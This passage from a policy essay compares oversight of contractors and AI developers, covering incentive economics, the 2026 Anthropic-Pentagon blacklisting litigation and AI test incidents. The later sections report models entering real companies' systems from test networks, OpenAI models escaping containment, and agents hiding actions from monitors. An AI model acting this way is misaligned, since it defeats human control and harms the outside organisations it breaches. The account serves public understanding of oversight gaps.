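| 8 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The agency's power to penalise therefore depends on its power to inspect, and enforcing a stricter standard requires better inspection. If the agency requires more than 8 units of safety effort, the contractor is better off giving up the work. The other agency has reason to object at much lower requirements, because each required unit of safety effort, up to 7, reduces the schedule effort it receives by one unit.

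The rates of 7 and 4 resemble the fees on the nuclear aircraft only by coincidence. Those fees were fixed in advance, so GE did not earn more by finishing a turbine sooner. The AEC would have had little leverage if it had used its fees as a threat, because its contracts covered slightly more than half of the two companies' estimated costs but only a little over a third of their fees, and it had no control over the rest of the fees. At the DOE sites where contractors lost fees over safety failings, a single agency controlled the whole fee.

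A fixed fee may help safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if an important task cannot be measured, the best contract may pay a flat amount, because any reward for the measurable task would draw effort away from the other. They add that a customer can use constraints instead of rewards. For example, it can forbid running a test machine with a bypassed interlock without having to offer a larger reward than the one for meeting the schedule. For its Janus reactors, the Army pays each company for reaching milestones, which is the opposite of a flat fee.

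### When the customers work against each other

The example assumes that each agency pays only for its own task. The economist Avinash Dixit considered the case where agencies can also reward or punish the contractor's work for others. An agency that wants safety has a reason to punish effort on the schedule, because that effort could have gone into safety.

Suppose both agencies in the example also pay a fixed sum, from which they can make deductions. The safety agency deducts 3.5 for each unit of schedule effort, which leaves the contractor earning 3.5 a unit on the schedule and 4 on safety. The contractor switches entirely to safety and does 4 units. The other agency responds by deducting 1 for each unit of safety effort, so the contractor goes back to the schedule and does 3.5 units. The agencies' deductions have cut its total effort in half, and it is again doing no work on safety.

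In Dixit's fuller models, the incentives are weak but do not disappear. In *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations*, Dixit (1997) used this result to explain why public bodies, which often answer to several masters, tend to have weaker incentives than private firms. On this view, the contractor gains something from having two customers because it can work less hard, but neither customer gets much for its money.

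Customers who will not cooperate might still be able to limit the damage. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes "contingent monitoring". For instance, a contractor that does very well on the schedule can expect closer monitoring of its safety work. Under this arrangement, a contractor whose aversion to risk falls fast enough as it gets richer will treat the two tasks as helping each other rather than competing. This condition is demanding, and a procurement office would have trouble checking it.

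### Why two overseers may be harder to win over

All of this assumes that officials are honest and have different goals. If they can be bribed, or hope to work for the contractor later, the government may do better to divide their powers. Economists call it capture when an overseer starts to serve the firm it is supposed to control.

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting oversight among several self-interested regulators can make them harder to capture. The argument depends on the regulators having different information and not sharing it.

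Suppose an inspector finds a defect and the contractor wants him to keep quiet. His silence is worth $100,000 to the contractor if a second inspector, who looks at other parts of the work, has found nothing. It is worth only $40,000 if she has found something too, because the contractor will then lose part of its fee anyway. The first inspector doesn't know what the second has found, so he can be sure of a deal only if he asks for no more than $40,000. The government can keep him honest with a reward slightly above that. A single inspector who had seen everything would know when his silence was worth $100,000, so the government would have to offer him a larger reward.

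The inspector in this example makes only offers that the contractor is certain to accept. Laffont and Martimort need the same assumption, and call such offers "safe". Separation would help less if the inspector risked refusal by asking for $100,000. It would fail if the two inspectors shared information and agreed on a joint price.

*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) applies a similar idea to accidents. In its model, one official may inspect a firm before an accident and another may investigate afterwards. A firm that bribes the inspector to hide its carelessness risks the investigator discovering both. If one official does both jobs, the firm can spread its favours over more occasions, which makes them easier to arrange. The fine is the firm's entire incentive payment, the same threat that worked in the example with *s* and *t*.

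Splitting the work can also backfire. Hiriart and colleagues cite earlier research in which several officials each demand their own bribe and the total becomes excessive. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that two regulators reduce the extra profit a firm can earn from knowing its costs better than they do, but also make its output less efficient. The firm loses from having two overseers, and everyone else initially does too. However, two regulators find it harder to reopen a bargain later, which helps a government that has trouble keeping its promises.

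### Which assumptions matter

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different powers. Laffont and Martimort divide the power to inspect, whereas the example with *s* and *t* divides the power to pay and penalise. A government could have two independent inspectors and still put the whole fee at risk if either one gave a bad report.

A government that must choose should first identify the risk it wants to avoid. Dividing the payments is likely to do harm if its officials are honest but have different goals. If they share a goal but one of them might be too friendly with the contractor, a second overseer is worth having. The choice also depends on whether the tasks compete for the same engineers. If careful welding also means fewer repairs and an earlier delivery, paying for speed will also produce some safety.

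The nuclear aircraft does not fit either theory well. Both customers wanted speed, and in its review GAO did not accuse anyone of taking favours. The companies had an advantage because the Air Force had agreed to generous terms before the AEC began negotiating.

Other evidence, mostly from work that is not dangerous, supports parts of the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of American electronics companies, which tended to sell their products through their own employees rather than independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. They also note that fast-food franchisees kept most of what their restaurants earned, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Neither finding involves a second customer, but both fit the idea that people who look after someone else's property should not have too much of their pay depend on one measurable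 result.

*Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector* (Dixit 2002) reviews case studies of public bodies, particularly in fields such as education and training. Hiriart and colleagues offer examples from risk regulation but no tests. Canada's transport department used to set aviation safety rules, run airports and investigate crashes, until worries about its independence led the government to create a separate board for investigations. DOE did the opposite, merging the office that helped its sites follow safety rules with the office that checked their compliance. The economists doubted that this was wise, and DOE separated the two functions again in 2014. None of this research compares accident rates between contractors with one government customer and those with two.

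## Whether an AI developer's limits bind a military customer

General Electric refused to accept nuclear fuel until the government agreed to cover its losses. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic also held out over a contract term with the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), but this term restricted what the department could do with the product. The department stopped buying from Anthropic and then tried to stop its other contractors from dealing with the company at all.

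Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that can answer questions, write code and, with suitable tools, carry out tasks by itself. American defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024. Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out facts that neither side contested.

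### From a contract to a blacklist

The department began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms in March 2025. Its two-year prototype agreement with Anthropic followed in July. The platform companies had accepted a usage policy looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

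The department did not seem to mind these usage restrictions at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In the autumn of 2025 it wanted to put Claude on its own platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services.

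Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

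Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth directed his department to make the designation. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

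Other agencies acted quickly. The NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. On March 4 Anthropic received formal notices from Hegseth under two statutes. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and told him, "I think we are very close here."

### Who should decide what the model is used for

The Pentagon's best argument is that the President and the Secretary, unlike a software company, answer to voters, Congress and the courts for what the military does. A commander also has to know in advance whether a tool will work, and an officer with four minutes to respond to incoming missiles cannot wait for a company's permission. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions.

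The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. A customer can still reasonably object to a restriction on something it has no plans to do, because keeping the restriction in the contract gives the supplier a say in what it covers. People disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, or how much human involvement keeps a weapon from being autonomous.

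Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows the limits of its own product. Nobody would have accused Boeing of seizing a veto over NASA if it had refused to run Starliner's thrusters outside their qualified range. Amodei told Michael that the restrictions were based on how the models behave, including how they fail, and that he was not questioning the department's operational expertise. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

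This argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic did make a technical claim about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But its main worry was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. The company also told Reuters that it opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Many people would agree, but knowing how a model fails does not give a company special authority on constitutional rights.

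A seller does not need special authority to turn down a sale, though, and a buyer can go elsewhere without proving that the seller is dangerous. In her March injunction, Lin (2026) said that the department could move to other AI providers as long as it did so lawfully. It could have ended its contracts and removed Claude, but the administrative law blog Notice & Comment observed that it did not use these ordinary procurement channels. The lawsuits were about what else the government may do to a company that refuses its terms.

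### What Anthropic can do once the model is delivered

The only analysis behind one of the two designations was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines.

The evidence before Lin showed that once Anthropic delivers the model to the department or a prime contractor, the model is static, and Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the software that records them cannot block anything. To change the model, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it.

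These facts came from declarations by Anthropic's own executives. But the government, which ran the systems and had strong reason to dispute the declarations, offered no evidence against them. By the summer it had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use.

The usage policy was therefore only a promise by the customer. Anthropic had almost no chance of discovering a breach by the department unless somebody reported it. An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation in a conversation with another of the department's software suppliers. Amodei later assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

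Anthropic has more control before delivery because it trains the model, and a model that has learned to refuse a kind of request will keep refusing it wherever it runs. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, found that it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

The department's tests can find many such refusals but not all of them. If Claude refused one realistic prompt in 1,000, a test of 3,000 such prompts would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding no refusals. The tests also provide little evidence about situations that the testers did not think of, which are common in war.

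| Power | Anthropic over the department | The department over Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| To inspect | None after delivery | Tests each model before using it |
| To set requirements | Through the usage policy and the model's training | Can make "all lawful uses" a condition of buying |
| To order a change | None | Can ask for a new model, but Anthropic has to agree to train it |
| To stop work | Can decline to supply the next model | Can remove Claude whenever it likes |
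| To penalise | Can end the contract or sue, if it learns of a breach | Can end contracts and exclude the company |

The department has the stronger position in nearly every row. Its only way to make Anthropic train a model the company does not want to train is the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use but did not.

### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two statutes that require challenges in different courts. Under the title 41 statute, a company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic challenged the designation under the other statute, the President's ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors in Lin's court in San Francisco.

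| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A concern in 2010 about attacks on military networks | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
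| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Exclusion upheld, September 25 |

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress wrote that definition to deal with covert acts such as planting malicious code, but Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. She saw no explanation of why the government considered a stubborn negotiator a saboteur. Many technology suppliers could put something harmful in an update, so Anthropic differed only in that it had asked questions and publicly criticised the department.

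Before using section 3252, Hegseth also had to determine that no less intrusive measure would do and tell Congress which ones he had considered. His letters to the congressional committees did not discuss any. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude and remove it from the department's systems, which Anthropic had offered to help with.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost on one claim, that the President's order exceeded his powers. MeriTalk reported that the ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

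A month later the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had already stopped it from doing things government users asked for. He also cited the argument over the military operation. He reasoned that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the department could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude would fail to engage.

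The decision depended heavily on the meaning of "manipulate". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, only what a company does to the product matters, not its motives. The majority also treated any missed procedural steps as harmless, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

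Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that an American company openly building safety restrictions into its products was not that kind of threat. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes her as arguing that Anthropic met the statute's definition of a risk, but this must be a mistake, because that was the majority's view.)

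Her objection is hard to answer because every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If a trained refusal counts as manipulation, all of them meet that part of the definition. The Secretary must still find that excluding a company is necessary for national security, but judges rarely overrule such findings. When the same three judges refused to suspend the exclusion in April, they were reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI during a war.

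### Where the rulings conflict

The courts applied different statutes, so one designation could be lawful and the other not. They also seem to disagree about the facts, since Lin accepted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and Katsas thought it could do so through training. Both can be right, because Anthropic cannot change a model it has delivered but can train the next one to refuse. Lin thought the department could protect itself by testing each new model and declining any it disliked. Katsas evidently thought a reasonable Secretary might not want to rely on the tests.

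Katsas and Lin cannot both be right about why the department excluded Anthropic. Katsas held that it did so because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's advocacy. The timing does not show which judge is right, since Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same statement. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas, because he demanded Anthropic's agreement and did not ask for silence. Michael's memorandum supports Lin, because he listed the company's increasingly hostile dealings with the press among the reasons the risk had risen.

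A refusal to accept the term could plausibly explain why the department wanted Claude off its own systems, but it is a poor explanation for banning Claude from agencies that have nothing to do with defence, or for forbidding a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for payroll. Lin was also judging these wider measures, which helps explain why she saw retaliation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor. A Trump-aligned think tank filed a brief supporting the Pentagon that used Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of advanced AI against it (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant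 legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case.

The Pentagon can meanwhile keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Those contractors can use Claude in the rest of their business, because Lin struck down Hegseth's broader order. After the August ruling, a law firm told contractors in a note on Mondaq that "the designation" was no longer in effect, but that was true only of the designation under section 3252.

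### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban and published some of the wording. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where the law, regulations or department policy require human control. A few days later, the two sides added that the department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

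These terms cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's restrictions but are narrower. The weapons clause forbids only what some other rule already forbids, and the department writes its own policy on autonomous weapons. OpenAI maintained the contract holds the department to the rules as they stood at signing. If that is wrong, the department could loosen the restriction by revising its policy. The surveillance clause covers only intentional use, whereas Anthropic had worried that Claude might collect more than its user intended.

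OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, keep control of its own safety filters, and keep engineers with security clearances involved. If this works as described, OpenAI could have more practical control under a permissive contract than Anthropic had under a restrictive one, because it could see and block some of the use.

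Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a memorandum to his staff that was later leaked to the press. He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. Still, it isn't clear what would happen if a filter blocked something lawful that the department badly wanted to do. Katsas's reasoning about trained refusals seems to apply to filters too, so the Pentagon could exclude OpenAI on the same grounds if the two came into conflict.

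If developers put a restriction only in the contract, they may never find out that the customer has broken it. If they build it into the product, they can enforce it, but the department can then call it a supply chain risk.

Other suppliers have published much less about their terms. Hegseth's January order applied to all of them. He told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, that they had never raised such concerns, and that they would never hold a veto over the department.

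### When a rival will supply the same thing

Anthropic could refuse to sell Claude for autonomous weapons, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying another company's model for them. Suppose five developers make models that are good enough, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is only about 33 per cent. If fear of exclusion lowers each developer's chance to 50 per cent, the chance that all five refuse falls to about 3 per cent.

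The government's measures may well have had this effect. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures stayed in place. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company.

But developers do not decide independently. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and if enough of them had persuaded their employers to insist on the same restrictions, the Pentagon would have had no other developer to turn to. An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer might break antitrust law, and would be fragile anyway, because the first company to give in would win the contracts.

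A refusal can still cause delay when the product is hard to replace. Hegseth's department had six months to remove Claude, and he would have had little reason to threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act if another model had been just as good. In April, while government lawyers were defending the designation, the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for cybersecurity. News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. A developer with a clear technical lead therefore has some bargaining power until its rivals catch up.

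The delay may not make anyone safer. If Anthropic was right that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a rival's model might be no better, and its maker might know less about how it fails. The Pentagon could also run a model that anyone can download, without negotiating with a supplier. Anthropic's refusal did keep its own engineers out of work they thought dangerous, and it made public a disagreement that would otherwise have stayed in contract drafts.

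### Leaving the limits to Congress

Many people on both sides could accept that Congress should set these limits. If the Pentagon may use AI for anything lawful, the law is the only limit, and anyone who finds it too loose should try to change it. A statute against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would bind the department whichever model it bought, and would not lapse when a contract ended. It would answer Hegseth's complaint about unelected technology executives, because elected legislators would write it. It would also address Amodei's complaint that surveillance law is out of date.

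The main objection to a ban is that AI changes faster than Congress legislates. A ban written for today's models might also block much more reliable ones later, including those in defensive weapons that have to react faster than a person can. Congress could address this by making the ban expire after a few years unless renewed, or by exempting systems that pass specified tests.

Enforcement would be harder. A statute would give the department a stronger reason to obey than Anthropic's usage policy did, but somebody would still have to check what it was doing on classified systems. Congress could give that job to inspectors with security clearances and access to records of how the military uses each model. A Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers would help with accidents that the suppliers hear about, but it would be much less useful for a model like Claude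 Gov, whose developer cannot see what happens after delivery.

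## Whether anyone outside an AI developer can order a stop

Inspectors with security clearances could watch how the military uses a finished model, but they would arrive too late for a hazard that appears while the developer is still training or testing the model. In 2026 several models broke into real organisations' computers at that stage, during tests that a contractor ran for their developers.

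### The tests at Irregular

Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv, tests AI models before their release. It builds imitation computer networks and asks a model to break into them, so the developer can judge what a criminal might do with the model. Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI entered outsiders' systems during these tests.

The models could reach the internet from networks that were supposed to be sealed. Irregular also admits in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers made up a name for the target company in one test without noticing that it matched a real website. In a handful of runs, models mistook the real site for part of the exercise.

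Irregular ran the networks, so it was best placed to isolate them, but its customers could have checked that it had. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, and nobody confirmed this before the tests began. Anthropic had also left off the filters and monitoring it uses for public versions, because it wanted to measure what the models could do, so isolation was the main protection for everybody else.

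The companies described their shares of the blame differently. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". OpenAI gave a similar explanation in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between the two firms and lists checks that both failed to make. Anthropic promised to fix the problem as if it alone were responsible.

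Google said nothing publicly about the May tests until The Wall Street Journal reported on them in September. Google thought it did not need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). By Google's account, Gemini stopped by itself in each case once it identified the systems as real, but it had already entered three companies' systems.

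Irregular accepted that it had left internet access on, but argued that all the disclosures concerned one underlying issue rather than separate incidents. Woodward, an outside critic, told The Record that breaches with a shared cause are still separate breaches. His argument is stronger, because Anthropic alone reported three incidents in three different test scenarios.

Either the developer or Irregular could have stopped a test at any time, but neither company noticed Anthropic's earliest incident, in April, until Anthropic began searching its records on July 23. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Automatic alarms were little help because, as Irregular points out, the logs of a hacking test are full of hacking activity even when the test goes as planned.

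Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day it started investigating, but did not notify Irregular until four days later, on July 27. If another developer's model was in the same faulty test during those four days, Anthropic's decision did not protect anyone from that model, because only Irregular could stop the test for every customer.

### Who stopped the work, and who let it restart

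Anthropic had gone looking because of a separate, more serious failure at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Both developers stopped some of their work over the following weeks. In every case the developer itself ordered the stop and decided when to resume.

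| Stoppage | What it covered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from July 23 | All cybersecurity tests, and later some of its riskier training | A review by METR, under discussion in July |
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | None named |
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run until August 28 | None named |
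| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | None reported before training resumed |

METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Reinforcement learning trains models by trial and reward, and developers use it heavily to teach models to carry out long tasks.

During the August pause, OpenAI delayed its largest training run but continued smaller runs and tests, partly to gather evidence about whether the largest run would be safe, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the July attack, OpenAI's staff had reviewed the suspended work task by task and decided which tasks could restart. Much of the work on Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, stayed suspended until it met stricter security rules.

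OpenAI also gave its staff a rule for stopping work. Automatic monitors check a model's internal activity and tool use, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

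This rule is better than the one at NASA before *Columbia*, where engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger. It is still slow for software, because up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. It also depends on employees to interrupt their own company's most valuable work. OpenAI did devote substantial computing power to the monitors, which by its estimate need about a fifth as much as the model activity they watch.

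The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and they found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, restarted training on October 1 and announced the restart about three weeks later. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company maintained an agent could not trivially use any of these routes while hiding from the monitors, but the public had no other evidence for this claim.

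On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified this. They could inspect the systems because OpenAI let them, and OpenAI did not need their agreement to restart the training.

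These stoppages show that a developer will sometimes halt profitable work without an order. But both companies acted only after models had entered other people's systems. Rivals also have little reason to join a pause that outsiders can't verify, because they can't tell how much work has stopped.

### What governments can order

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. Britain's AI Security Institute works in much the same way. The two institutes know more about these models than other outside bodies do, but neither can demand access to a model, order changes, halt a training run or fine anyone.

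In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* reports that the administration told developers the scheme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Even the models it covers would be examined after most of their training.

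Public testers can also create hazards. The British institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, in tests where it had deliberately switched internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off. It found no resulting harm and no escape, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*. Unlike Irregular, the institute had chosen the open connection, but outsiders still depended on it to keep the test under control.

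The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT. It can demand documents and evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. These are requests under the Act, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

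These powers suit a product on sale better than a training run. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But it also calls on developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, so the Commission might claim some authority over training, particularly of a new version of a model already on sale. A developer would probably contest this. The Commission also can't switch off computers in Texas, and a company willing to leave the European market could escape most of the pressure.

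American states have focused on making developers disclose more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured, but a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify. The breaches at Irregular injured nobody, so developers probably did not have to report them under this law.

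Illinois SB 315 adds outside audits of developers' safety practices. An auditor might have asked Anthropic how it knew that Irregular's networks were sealed, which nobody did. But audits are periodic, and a model can escape from a test in an afternoon. An auditor who found a dangerous run in progress would still need the company or a court to stop it.

The US government's most plausible way to force a stop may be through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its consumer protection agency. The law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC's investigation of several AI companies to compel testimony and documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The FTC can ask a federal judge for an injunction against a company that is breaking, or about to break, the laws the agency enforces. To stop a training run, it would have to show that the training was an unfair or deceptive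 practice, perhaps because the developer had misled people about its safeguards. A judge could act within days in an emergency, but only if the FTC already knew about the run.

Other federal powers are poorly suited to ordering a stop. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, mainly lets the government make companies produce things. The President's emergency economic powers concern threats from abroad. No federal statute plainly lets an official halt an American company's training run because it is dangerous.

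### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company commits to monitoring its models during training and use, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hiring an independent outside auditor. A committee of independent board members receives the findings of the internal team and the auditor and makes sure the problems are dealt with.

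Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force and no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also leaves open who the auditors will be and exactly what they must test.

The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Separately, a government task force that Trump announced in October is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

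The accord has the same weakness that investigators found in the space shuttle program, where the program paid the staff who checked its safety. A developer that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one. The board committee is more promising because directors can overrule managers who are behind schedule, although even independent directors are still part of the company. OpenAI already has a similar arrangement: under commitments it made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025, a safety committee of its non-profit parent can halt the release of a model. The committee also oversees safety during development, but its power to stop a training run is less explicit.

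On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators from another organisation in the company. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. Someone who sees the test networks and training logs every day has a much better chance of noticing a fault than an auditor who visits once a year. METR and Redwood's pilot review supports this, since they found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed or not fixed even though they had only temporary access.

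A company will hesitate to ignore evaluators who can publish their objections without permission or take them straight to a regulator. Evaluators who can only tell the company's managers are in the same position as Army Reactors, which could visit SL-1 and advise but not give orders. The pledges are also voluntary, so a company could end the arrangement just when the evaluators became inconvenient.

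| Body | Inspect | Set requirements | Order a change | Stop work | Penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes | Voluntary | Voluntary guidance | None | None | None |
| European Commission | Law | Law | Law | Law, for models on the European market | Law |
| California and Illinois | Law: incident reports in California, audits in Illinois | Law, though in California developers write their own safety plans | No direct power | Through a court at most | Law: fines in California |
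| FTC | Law | Law, on unfair or deceptive practices | Law, by an order or settlement | Law, through a court | Law, in some cases |
| White House accord | Voluntary, by an auditor | Voluntary, by the company | Voluntary, by a board committee | Voluntary, by a board committee | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

The European Commission has all five powers, but mostly over models already on sale. The people closest to the training have only the access the developer gives them.

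### Putting the government in charge of the work

Some people think the government should take part in building advanced AI so it would not have to ask for access. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or surpasses people at all mental tasks. The executive branch would hold long-term contracts with AI developers, cloud companies and data centres. The commission did not settle who would direct the technical work, so in practice the developers' engineers might continue to do so.

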